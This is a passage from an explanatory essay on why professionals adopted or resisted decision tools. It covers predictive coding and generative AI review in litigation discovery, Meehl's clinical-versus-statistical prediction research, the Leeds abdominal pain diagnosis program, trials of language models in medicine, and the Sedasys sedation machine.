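The City's reviewers were salaried staff, so hourly billing cannot explain its refusal. Peck noted that some suppliers charge more for TAR than for keyword searching, but that the saving in review time usually makes up for the difference. A legal department that pays fixed salaries would still get the supplier's bill, though, and might never see the saving. Expense and distrust between the two sides are enough to explain the City's refusal.

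A year later, another judge in the same court did compel the City to use TAR. Three Black New Yorkers had challenged a rule that reserved half the places in certain housing lotteries for local residents. The City's lawyers were reading documents one by one, and the plaintiffs complained repeatedly about the pace. In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker described telling the City to finish reading the files of the people it had already started on and use TAR to speed up the rest. Peck's decision in *Hyles* did not bind her, and the search in that case had barely begun, whereas Parker could see that the City's existing method was too slow.

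The City's attitude changed once it had the software running. The plaintiffs later proposed more than 800 extra search terms, which the City said would mean reviewing another 90,000 documents at a cost of about $248,000. The City accepted a slightly shorter list on condition that it could use TAR to reduce the number of documents it had to review. By then the plaintiffs were objecting, because they believed the City's lawyers had trained the software with too narrow an idea of what was relevant.

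### England's duty to explain

A judge can also make lawyers justify refusing to use predictive coding. In October 2012, Delaware judge Travis Laster told both sides in a dispute over the Hooters restaurant chain to use it or show why they should not. The defendant agreed to use it. The plaintiff said it had too few documents for predictive coding to save money, and Laster accepted that.

England turned this approach into a general rule for its Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial cases. A pilot began in January 2019, and the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD* made it permanent, largely unchanged, in October 2022. Opposing lawyers must cooperate to keep disclosure (the English term for discovery) efficient, including by using technology. When a case requires searches, they must discuss TAR and try to agree on its use. The court may also order the use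 of specified software.

The duty to explain is in the Ministry of Justice's *Disclosure Review Document*, the form that parties complete before the first case management hearing. Parties "are to consider" using technology, and if they decide against TAR they "should explain" why. They should do so "particularly" when they have more than 50,000 documents to review, so a party with 30,000 should explain too, though lawyers often describe this as a rule for cases with more than 50,000. The form is only necessary where someone seeks a search for documents, and the practice direction excludes several kinds of case, including competition claims.

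The form does not define a good reason or set a penalty for a poor one. A party that fails to engage constructively with the form as a whole risks being ordered to pay costs or losing its own request for documents. A party that cooperates and writes that its documents are unsuitable for TAR has probably done enough, unless the judge or the other side challenges that reason. The rule is still a weak mandate, since it requires a party to give a reason for not using TAR.

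### Whether the rulings changed practice

The best evidence that permission had an effect is the order of events. RAND found no publicised use with a named court at the end of 2011, a string of reported cases followed *Da Silva Moore*, and Keeling and colleagues described predictive coding as common in large reviews by 2020. English lawyers also took up TAR quickly after 2016, while they were still free to ignore it. But the software improved over the same years, and companies accumulated more email. Nobody seems to have counted how many cases used TAR before and after the rulings. Reported decisions are a poor substitute for that count, because parties that agree on TAR and use it without trouble rarely produce one.

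Court approval did not remove every obstacle. Nine years after *Da Silva Moore*, an interviewer asked Peck why more lawyers were not using predictive coding. He blamed opponents whose demands for heavy involvement and complicated checks discouraged producing parties from using it. EDRM's *A Case Where TAR Wasn't Required May Be the Best Case* (2022), which quotes his answer, recommends citing *Hyles* in reply to such opponents, because Peck's ruling there left the choice of method to the party doing the search. Lost fees may also have played a part, but Peck's explanation fits even the salaried lawyers in *Hyles*, who expected disputes over training documents.

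Merger reviews are an exception. When the US antitrust agencies investigate a merger, they can demand huge numbers of documents. By 2016, the law firm Jones Day thought predictive coding was becoming standard in responses to these demands, and both agencies include conditions for technology-assisted review in their model requests. The companies normally cannot close the deal until they have complied and a waiting period has passed, so delay costs them far more than their lawyers could earn from slow reading. This suggests that clients' need for speed may do more to spread predictive coding than judges' approval does.

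There is less evidence about the English duty to explain. Eighteen months after the rules became permanent, the barrister Nicola Phillipson wrote in an article also called *Practice Direction 57AD* that they were still "slowly filtering through" to lawyers and courts. In *How technology assisted review is helping parties to work smarter*, the law firm B P Collins describes TAR as increasingly standard in large cases, but the firm is promoting its services and gives no figures for how often TAR is used.

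A recent official survey does not settle the matter either. The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026) summarises the survey's 215 responses, collected between November 2025 and February 2026, but does not report how many respondents used TAR. Only 19 per cent thought the new disclosure rules as a whole had succeeded. About two thirds said disclosure now made up a larger share of the cost of a case, and they most often blamed the procedural work, including the form in which lawyers explain their decisions about TAR. Even if the duty to explain led some lawyers to use the software, the paperwork it required may have cancelled out the savings.

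Sixty-seven per cent of respondents also opposed making TAR or AI compulsory above a set number of documents. The list of respondents includes solicitors, barristers, judges and suppliers of disclosure software, but not the clients who pay for disclosure. Compulsion would benefit the suppliers financially and hurt firms that bill for reading documents. Some respondents wanted clearer guidance on how to check the software and on whether "TAR" covers generative AI. The working group hoped to consult on changes in late 2026 or early 2027.

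*Winfield* shows that a court order can get a defendant to use technology-assisted review and perhaps to see its advantages. But such orders are too rare to show what effect a general requirement would have.

### How a good score can hide a bad search

The party that runs TAR chooses the training documents, decides when to stop and calculates the results. If courts approve the method without requiring disclosure, a party could use a respectable statistic to hide a poor search. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) examines how this might happen, by accident or on purpose.

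Lawyers could leave emails from a certain mailing list out of the training documents, and the software might never recognise relevant emails from that list. They could stop training before the software had learned to find a small cluster of documents. Someone could even alter a document so that the software misclassifies it. Companies that are often in court have a further advantage, because they can test software on documents from old cases and learn where it does badly.

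The usual accuracy figures would not reveal some of these failures because they cover the whole collection at once. Suppose a plaintiff asks for documents on pricing and on safety complaints, and the defendant trains one model to find both. The collection holds 9,000 relevant documents about pricing and 1,000 about safety complaints. If the software finds 7,900 of the pricing documents and 100 of the safety documents, the defendant can truthfully report recall of 80 per cent (8,000 of 10,000). But the software has missed nine tenths of the safety documents, which may matter most.

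One remedy is to show the other side the training documents, as MSL did. When Peck surveyed the cases in *Rio Tinto*, American judges disagreed about whether they could require this. Some had ordered it, while one found no authority to do so and urged the defendant to reconsider. Peck had told MSL in 2011 that it would have to give its training documents to the women's lawyers, but by 2015 he thought there were other ways to check the review, such as estimating recall at the end and sampling the rejected documents. Newer systems keep learning throughout the review, so the first training documents matter less.

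Guha and colleagues also preferred to test the results. They concluded that abuse was possible but preventable, partly because courts can already punish it. They proposed better accuracy measures and shared benchmarks instead of routine access to the other side's process. In the example above, the defendant would have to report recall separately for pricing and safety. Defence lawyers complain that plaintiffs use demands for openness to run up costs and extract confidential information.

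A party can hide documents just as easily with badly chosen keywords or careless readers, and courts seldom ask for recall estimates when a party uses either. Requiring only TAR users to disclose their results would place an extra burden on the better method, which Peck warned against. A rule that required the same recall estimate from everyone would avoid this, and would probably also favour TAR, since its users usually calculate the figure anyway.

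### Generative AI reaches the courts

In the summer of 2026, two judges in the Northern District of California took different approaches to disclosure within days of each other. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accused the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 keyword searches, then use Relativity's aiR for Review, the generative AI tool in Keeling's 2026 comparison, to decide which of the remaining documents were relevant. It told the plaintiffs that it had used no training set, that the tool would make the final decisions and that people would check a sample of those decisions.

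The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to skip the keyword step and run the tool on everything. They also asked for its error rate, the number of people checking its decisions and its elusion estimates (the share of rejected documents that were relevant). Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of this in an order she signed on 30 June. An interim order in the case already required each side to disclose any plan to filter out documents with TAR. Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR and found that LinkedIn had disclosed enough. To investigate LinkedIn's process further, the plaintiffs would have to identify a specific deficiency. According to Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, the plaintiffs could point only to the size of the target population, 204,444 documents, which Beeler thought insufficient.

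DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. But nobody raised that question, so Beeler never had to rule on it. In 2012 lawyers had waited for a judge to approve TAR, whereas LinkedIn went ahead without asking. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomes the result, arguing that generative AI merely replaces one prediction engine with another inside a familiar procedure.

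Plaintiffs must show a deficiency before they can see the figures most likely to reveal one. They can still look for gaps, such as a known email that never turned up. Even the figures would not have revealed every gap, because an elusion estimate covers only the documents the tool rejected, not those the keywords had already excluded. If the keywords caught 70 per cent of the relevant documents and the tool then found 88 per cent of those, as it did in Keeling's comparison, LinkedIn would produce about 62 per cent of the total. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the search terms within 21 days, which may help the plaintiffs more than the statistics would have.

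On 2 July, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered more disclosure in the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) case against Uber. Uber was using the older kind of TAR, and its reviewers had marked only about 10 per cent of documents as relevant. The FTC thought the reviewers were too strict, while Uber blamed the low rate on broad search terms. Hixson wrote that there was no real way to tell who was right without data. He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant in the first training set, eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports. He refused to raise the recall target from 75 to 85 per cent because Uber's deadline was 11 days away.

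Checking a sample of 300 documents takes little work and is a fairly powerful test. If Uber's reviewers had wrongly rejected one document in twenty, the FTC should find about 15 mistakes. If it found none, the true error rate would very probably be below 1 per cent. But the sample tests the judgment of the people who trained the software, and cannot show how many relevant documents the software then missed.

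The two orders are compatible because the FTC could point to a suspiciously low figure and could not see Uber's training decisions, while the plaintiffs in *Schulte* had an agreed disclosure rule that LinkedIn had followed. Generative AI makes Hixson's remedy harder to copy, because a tool with no training set has no training documents to sample. The nearest equivalent is the written instructions that lawyers give the tool. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) advises lawyers to treat those instructions as confidential work product. No court has settled whether an opponent may see them, or the reasons the tool gives for each decision.

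For now, the parties can settle these questions themselves. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides agreed on rules specifically for generative AI review. A plaintiff who wants recall or elusion figures is more likely to get them by requiring them in such an agreement at the start than by asking a judge later.

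## Statistical diagnosis and prediction: resistance without much money at stake

Law firms that hesitated over TAR stood to lose fees. Many of the professionals who ignored statistical formulas for diagnosis and prediction were on salaries, so their behaviour helps show how much of the resistance lost income can explain.

### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to combine the facts already collected about a person. A clinician can think them over, perhaps with colleagues, and reach a judgement, or a clerk can put the same facts into a fixed formula.

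Suppose a college wants to predict students' first-year grades on a scale from 0 to 4. A formula might multiply the high school average by 0.6, multiply the percentile on an aptitude test by 0.01, and add the two. A student with an average of 3.0 who scored at the 80th percentile would get 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. These weights are invented, but a real formula would take its weights from the records of earlier students.

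In 1943 Theodore Sarbin tested a formula with these two inputs against college counsellors, who had both figures, several more test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. The counsellors predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well. Meehl found about 20 such comparisons. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the formula did at least as well in all but one, and that one, which Meehl scored as a win for the clinicians, had faulty statistics.

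Formulas can predict well even from vague information. In 1941 Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were psychiatrists' own impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Based on Grove and Meehl's figures for 343 patients, the scale predicted about 81 per cent of outcomes correctly and the hospital's psychiatrists about 45 per cent. The psychiatrists had a great deal of useful information but combined it badly.

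Formulas can predict better than clinicians partly because people are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg worked out a formula to imitate the ratings of each of 29 clinicians who had judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Every formula matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated, because it weighted the test scores the same way every time. The improvement was small, but later researchers found it again in other tasks.

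### What 136 studies found

William Grove and his colleagues later collected every comparison they could find between clinicians' and formulas' predictions about health or human behaviour, from cancer recovery to business failures and football results. They left out studies that gave the formula facts the clinicians lacked. In most of the 136 that remained, the clinicians had information the formula did not.

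Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the difference in accuracy was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, formulas did better than clinicians in 64 studies, about as well in 64 and worse in 8. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the method of analysis. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no field or type of clinician in common, and neither training nor experience did much to help clinicians match the formulas.

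Where formulas and clinicians were equally accurate, the case for using a formula depends on its cost. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But commercial formulas could cost more than a psychologist. In 1996 an automated report on a common personality test cost about $30, while a psychologist paid $30 an hour usually read the same test in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20.

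### Abdominal pain in Leeds

A surgeon who sees a patient with sudden abdominal pain has to decide quickly whether to operate. An inflamed appendix may burst if the surgeon waits, but about half of these patients have nothing that needs surgery. Around 1970, Tim de Dombal's group at the University of Leeds wrote a program to help with the diagnosis. A doctor recorded the symptoms on a structured form, and someone typed them in. The program then used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, to estimate the probability of each likely disease.

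Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a patient has either appendicitis or harmless pain, and that harmless pain is twice as common. The odds of appendicitis start at 1 to 2. If 60 per cent of appendicitis patients say the pain has moved to the lower right, but only 15 per cent of the others do, that symptom multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 2. A second symptom that is one and a half times as common in appendicitis as in harmless pain raises them to 6 to 2, a probability of 75 per cent. The Leeds program did this calculation for seven groups of diseases, with the simplifying assumption that symptoms are independent of one another.

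In 1971 the group ran the program on 304 patients at Leeds General Infirmary without telling the doctors its results. The program ranked the right disease first in 279 cases (91.8 per cent). The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6 per cent), even though these doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The doctors mistook harmless pain for appendicitis in 27 cases, and the program did so in six.

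The doctors' own performance improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 per cent, then moved back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. They suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of recording symptoms for a computer.

### The eight-hospital trial

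A much larger trial followed, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients seen before the system was introduced with 12,662 seen afterwards.

| | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
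| Inflamed appendices that burst before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Patients who died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, unlike the other three. Still, this was a before-and-after comparison, and doctors may work more carefully when they know someone is studying them.

In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the system's parts. Paper forms alone raised the first doctor's accuracy from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent. Adding the computer raised it to 64.8 per cent, so the forms accounted for more than half of the combined gain. Adding reports on each doctor's own results brought every hospital to 68 per cent or higher.

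The program did much worse than it had in 1971. Its first choice matched the final diagnosis in 68.2 per cent of 5,739 cases, or a little over 70 per cent counting the obvious cases that doctors hadn't bothered to enter. That was better than junior doctors working alone but no better than the full surgical team. Sutton (1989), reviewing the research in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, judged the computer less accurate than clinicians and the trials badly designed. Sutton accepted that patients had done better where hospitals introduced the system, but gave much of the credit to the forms and some to the feedback. This seems about right, since there is decent evidence that the computer, forms and feedback together help patients, but much less that the computer can match an experienced surgeon.

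The package was cheap. Each hospital needed £2,500 of hardware and £500 a year for maintenance, and some also needed a part-time assistant at about £3,000 a year. Eight hospitals with an assistant each would have spent £76,000 over two years. Adams and colleagues estimated direct savings of £210,000 over the same period, from fewer operations, fewer tests and shorter stays.

### How the system fell out of use

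In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England installed the computer-aided diagnosis system for a trial. A year later only two were still using it for routine care. Clyma and Lancaster interviewed chief executives, consultants and clerical staff to find out why, in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993). They identified three main causes: consultants did not support the system, junior doctors disliked it, and there was too little clerical help. By 1989, Sutton wrote, computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain was "little used".

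Where hospitals kept using the program, it seemed to get worse. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy at one Scottish centre fell from 78 to 55 per cent over 15 years, while the resident doctors' accuracy held steady. Susan Clamp, who co-wrote the paper and had worked on the original system, recalled an unpublished finding that doctors gradually stopped using it for obvious cases. If that happened in Scotland, the program was being used on harder cases each year, which would explain some of the decline. But a hospital that looked only at the accuracy figures would have had good reason to stop using it.

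Lost income explains almost nothing about why British hospital doctors mostly gave the system up. They drew salaries, and the program did not threaten their posts because it needed a doctor to examine the patient. Consultants could earn private fees, but hardly any from emergencies like these. The National Health Service, which both employed the doctors and paid for the care, stood to save money.

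However, the inconvenience fell on junior doctors, who had to fill in the form and use the slow computer on busy nights, while mainly the hospital benefited, from the empty beds. In the 1986 trial, doctors ran the computer in only 44.5 per cent of the cases in which they were supposed to consult it, and research assistants ran it in another 29.6 per cent. A hospital that adopted the system without paying for an assistant could expect much lower use, which is consistent with what happened in the north-western districts.

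### The psychologists' explanations

Meehl argued for using formulas for decades, at times with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust, and had many chances to hear why colleagues rejected them. Grove and Meehl attribute the resistance to fear of unemployment, damage to professional self-image, attachment to theories, a feeling that formulas dehumanise patients, dislike of computers that outdo people, and poor scientific education, which they thought was probably the most important cause. They did not survey practitioners, so this is the informed opinion of two committed advocates.

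Fear of unemployment is similar to the revenue explanation, since a salaried worker can lose a whole income at once. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 social workers who write reports for sentencing judges and learn that two of them, with a formula and a supervisor, could do the work of all 20. Those social workers would have an obvious reason to object, which the surgeons in Leeds and Manchester did not have.

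Pride is a more plausible motive for the surgeons. Grove and Meehl suggest that senior partners in a law firm would be unhappy to learn that paralegals could predict appeal rulings as well as they could, even if their jobs were safe. Consultants who gave the Leeds system no support may have felt the same way. But they may also have noticed that it was no more accurate than their own teams, and we can't tell from the interviews which reason mattered. Junior doctors showed little sign of hostility to computers as such. Of the 76 who answered a survey after the 1986 trial, four disapproved of the system on principle and about 30 per cent complained that it took too long when they were busy. Nearly all wanted it to be more widely available, though people who had just taken part in a trial may have been unusually keen.

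Ignorance of the research is a weak explanation here too, because the north-western districts had heard good reports of the system and installed it before letting it lapse. Ignorance may be a better explanation for American psychologists and social workers. According to Grove and Meehl, many of them did not know that anyone had ever made the comparison.

The belief that every case is unique comes in two versions. The simpler is that statistics describe groups and have no bearing on an individual. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The prisoner should obviously choose the one with one bullet, even though he will play only once.

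A clinician who knows something decisive that a formula leaves out should overrule it. Meehl's example was a professor whom a formula gives an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but who has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Clinicians can be wrong when they think they have found such an exception, however, and overruling the formula on yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if they are right more than half the time. Suppose a clinician and a formula make 100 such predictions and disagree on 20. If the clinician is right in 12 of those 20, the clinician makes four more correct predictions than the formula. Clinicians rarely beat formulas overall, so they must usually be wrong in at least half of their disagreements.

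Grove and Meehl concede that this does not prove deliberate overrides are a mistake. Most disagreements with the formula may come from clinicians weighing the ordinary facts inconsistently, and those cases could hide a smaller number of justified overrides. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. A doctor who follows the formula except in rare, clear-cut cases might well predict better than either the formula alone or a doctor's unaided judgment.

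### Where formulas became routine

Formulas became routine mainly where an organisation responsible for thousands of decisions made the people deciding individual cases use them. Life insurers, which pay for their own mistakes and can count them, are the oldest example. A doctor examines the applicant, but the insurer follows a strong actuarial finding when the doctor's recommendation conflicts with it.

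Parole has a similar history. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favoured each of 3,000 parolees. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In the 1970s the US federal parole authorities adopted guidelines that combined a short points score, based largely on criminal record, with the severity of the offence to set a range of months to serve. Officials could depart from the range but had to give reasons, so the guidelines were a mandate of the same kind as England's rule on TAR.

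In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, tells family doctors to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease with a formula called QRISK. Doctors' record systems can fill in most of the inputs automatically. No guideline told doctors to use the Leeds system, and someone had to type in every case. The health department helped pay for the 1986 trial, but hospitals were free to drop the system afterwards.

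### Language models and doctors

Large language models can read ordinary clinical notes, which removes the form-filling that wore out junior doctors in the 1980s. They have also revived Meehl's question of whether statistical methods predict better than clinicians, although a language model, unlike his formulas, may give different answers when given the same facts twice.

Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Many doctors evidently had better advice available than they used, though the researchers had written careful instructions for the model and the doctors had no training in prompting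 it. In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), the same group tested 92 doctors on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it and roughly matched the model alone.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest gap. It used 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, and both Microsoft's AI system and the doctors had to request each test result. The system reached the right diagnosis in up to 85.5 per cent of cases, while experienced general doctors averaged 20 per cent. But the doctors could not look anything up or consult a colleague, and few general doctors would handle such cases alone.

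Results from real clinics are more useful for judging adoption. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) followed 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, although patients did not report significantly better recoveries. OpenAI was a partner in the study, so it had an interest in the result. Penda also coached its staff and tracked whether they acted on the warnings, much as the project assistants had kept the Leeds system going.

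There is little evidence on how routinely doctors use AI for diagnosis. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, about two thirds of doctors said they used some form of AI in their work, but only about one in eight used it to help with diagnosis. More used it for paperwork such as visit notes and discharge instructions. The models have improved a great deal since then, and use has probably risen. But doctors who report using AI for diagnosis may consult it for every patient or only twice a year.

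## Sedasys: an approved sedation machine that left the market

The doctors who dropped the Leeds diagnosis program were on salaries and lost no income to it. American anaesthetists had far more to lose from Sedasys, a machine that let a nurse give patients propofol, a powerful sedative, during a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy (a camera examination of the gullet and stomach). They fought it for years, and its maker, Johnson & Johnson, withdrew it about 17 months after launch. Anaesthetists protecting their fees may be only part of the explanation. The company's main trial never compared the machine with an anaesthetist, and the hospitals that paid for it often could not keep the money it saved.

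### How the machine worked

Gastroenterologists already had two ways to sedate a patient. A nurse could give midazolam and an opioid under the doctor's direction, or an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist could give propofol. Midazolam leaves patients drowsy for hours, while propofol wears off in minutes. But a little too much propofol causes general anaesthesia and may stop the patient's breathing, and there is no antidote. Its American label therefore restricts its administration to people trained in general anaesthesia who are not also carrying out the procedure.

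Johnson & Johnson designed Sedasys as a third option. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how it worked. The nurse or doctor entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It would not start above 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or 6 milligrams a minute for an 80-kilogram patient, and it made staff wait three minutes between increases.

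During the procedure, Sedasys tracked blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also checked that the patient was still conscious by prompting them through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If blood oxygen fell below 96 per cent, the machine raised the flow of oxygen from 2 to 8 litres a minute. At 92 per cent it paused the propofol, then resumed at a lower rate once the reading recovered. If the patient stopped breathing or blood oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until someone restarted it by hand.

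Staff could partly override all this by pressing a button that gave a patient in discomfort a small extra dose. It worked even during an alarm, though the machine displayed a warning. In the main trial, staff pressed the button at least once in 77 per cent of colonoscopies.

### A trial against midazolam

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Sedasys, ran the trial at eight American sites in 2007. It randomly assigned 496 adults to the machine and 504 to the usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

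The main measure was a score that combined how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90 per cent with how long it stayed there. Lower scores were better. Oxygen at 85 per cent for 20 seconds, for example, would score 100.

| | Colonoscopy: Sedasys | Colonoscopy: midazolam | Upper endoscopy: Sedasys | Upper endoscopy: midazolam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
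| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Minutes to recover from sedation | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Doctors' satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |

In colonoscopy, the Sedasys group had a clearly smaller oxygen shortfall than the midazolam group. In upper endoscopy, the difference in scores could be due to chance. Two of the eight sites produced about 82 per cent of the midazolam group's total shortfall in colonoscopy, which suggests something unusual about the patients or care at those sites. Without them, the average scores were about 1.8 for Sedasys and 22.5 for midazolam, and the FDA found that the difference was still statistically significant.

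However, patients in the two groups stopped breathing about equally often. Everyone received at least 2 litres of oxygen a minute, but only Sedasys raised the flow automatically. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from the extra oxygen, which a nurse following a written rule could also have supplied.

Sedasys did worse on depth of sedation. Twelve of its patients went deeper than intended, against five in the midazolam group. Five of those Sedasys patients and one of the midazolam patients reached general anaesthesia, according to the FDA's notice of an appeal hearing, *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011). Numbers this small could differ by chance. None of the 496 Sedasys patients died or went into hospital, but a trial of this size can't rule out a rate of such events as high as about 1 in 165.

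The trial excluded people with a body mass index of 35 or more, people with diagnosed sleep apnoea and anyone whose procedure would probably take more than 45 minutes. Staff and patients knew which treatment each patient was getting. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) discloses that the principal investigator was a paid consultant to the company.

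The trial's most important omission was a group that received propofol from an anaesthetist. The trial validated Sedasys for colonoscopy as an alternative to midazolam given by a nurse, but it did not compare the machine with the anaesthetists whose fees it was supposed to save.

### Four years from recommendation to approval

In May 2009 a panel of outside experts on anaesthesia devices voted 8 to 2 to recommend approval with conditions, but the FDA's device centre rejected the machine in February 2010. The company appealed in March, the centre issued a formal denial in October, and the FDA agreed in November to a review by another panel.

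The centre treated the five cases of general anaesthesia as a serious warning. The company replied that none of those patients had stopped breathing or run low on oxygen. The centre also objected that nobody had tested whether the proposed training would prepare nurses to rescue a patient who was too deeply sedated. The company answered that the staff in the trial had received training and their patients had done well.

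They also disagreed about the comparison group. The centre wanted a trial against propofol given by trained anaesthesia staff, as the drug's label requires. The company argued that midazolam was the right comparison because Sedasys would replace it. That was a reasonable trial design, but it fit poorly with the company's later sales pitch, because a hospital that replaces midazolam saves no anaesthetist's fee. *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that the company also complained that the FDA had never mentioned such a comparison before the rejection. The two had met six times between 2002 and 2004, before the main trial began.

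The appeal panel never met. Shortly before the hearing, due in December 2011, the company withdrew its appeal and the FDA agreed to reopen the application, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Ethicon Endo-Surgery Reaches Settlement With FDA Over Propofol Device*. Approval came on 3 May 2013, with several restrictions:

- Only healthy adults, or those with mild illness, could have the machine's sedation, and only for colonoscopy or upper endoscopy.
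- One trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and take no part in the procedure.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.

The company could get the last restriction lifted by completing two further studies. The larger would enrol 7,430 patients and would fail if an anaesthesia professional had to rescue two of them. Even if patients needed such a rescue only once in 5,000 procedures, the study would have had a more than 40 per cent chance of failing.

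### The anaesthetists' objections

In 2004, before anyone applied to sell Sedasys, the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), the doctors' professional body, issued a statement with the nurse anaesthetists' association. It said that propofol "should be administered only by persons trained in the administration of general anesthesia", as quoted in the River Cities' Reader. The American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the FDA to remove this restriction from the drug's label. The ASA testified against the petition in 2005, and the FDA rejected it in August 2010. The ASA's *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010) reports that the FDA thought the risks justified the extra cost of an anaesthetist.

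The society argued that Sedasys itself had too little safety data, had limited ability to measure oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness (*ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, Becker's ASC Review). These objections are not equally good.

The society was right that data were scarce and that the machine could not rescue anyone. Sedasys could stop the propofol, but it couldn't lift a patient's jaw to open the airway or squeeze a breathing bag. A trained nurse can do both, though nobody had shown how reliably nurses would do so after the company's course. However, the only patient in the trial who needed a bag and mask was in the midazolam group, and gastroenterologists were free to use midazolam with no anaesthetist nearby.

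The complaint about monitoring is weaker. The experts who voted in 2009 thought the machine's extra monitoring raised the standard of care. *Sedation device could replace doctors* (Americus Times-Recorder, 2015), a reporter's eyewitness account of the machine at work in Toledo, Ohio, describes alarms at oxygen levels that an anaesthetist would probably have tolerated.

FDA reviewers shared the society's main worry even though they had no sedation fees to lose, which is good evidence that a reasonable person could have that worry for reasons other than money. Not all anaesthetists opposed the machine. The International Society of Anaesthetic Pharmacologists developed the training course for it, and an anaesthetist writing for KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, called colleagues "extremely shortsighted" for thinking they had to provide all sedation personally.

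The Americus Times-Recorder reports that once approval looked likely, the American Society of Anesthesiologists stopped opposing the machine outright and pushed for restrictive guidelines instead. At its annual meeting that October, the society held a session to help directors of anaesthesia services introduce Sedasys "in the safest and most efficient fashion" (American Society of Anesthesiologists, 2013). The society was now advising hospitals on how to use a machine that competed with its own members, though the guidelines may have been sensible.

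### Who would have kept the savings

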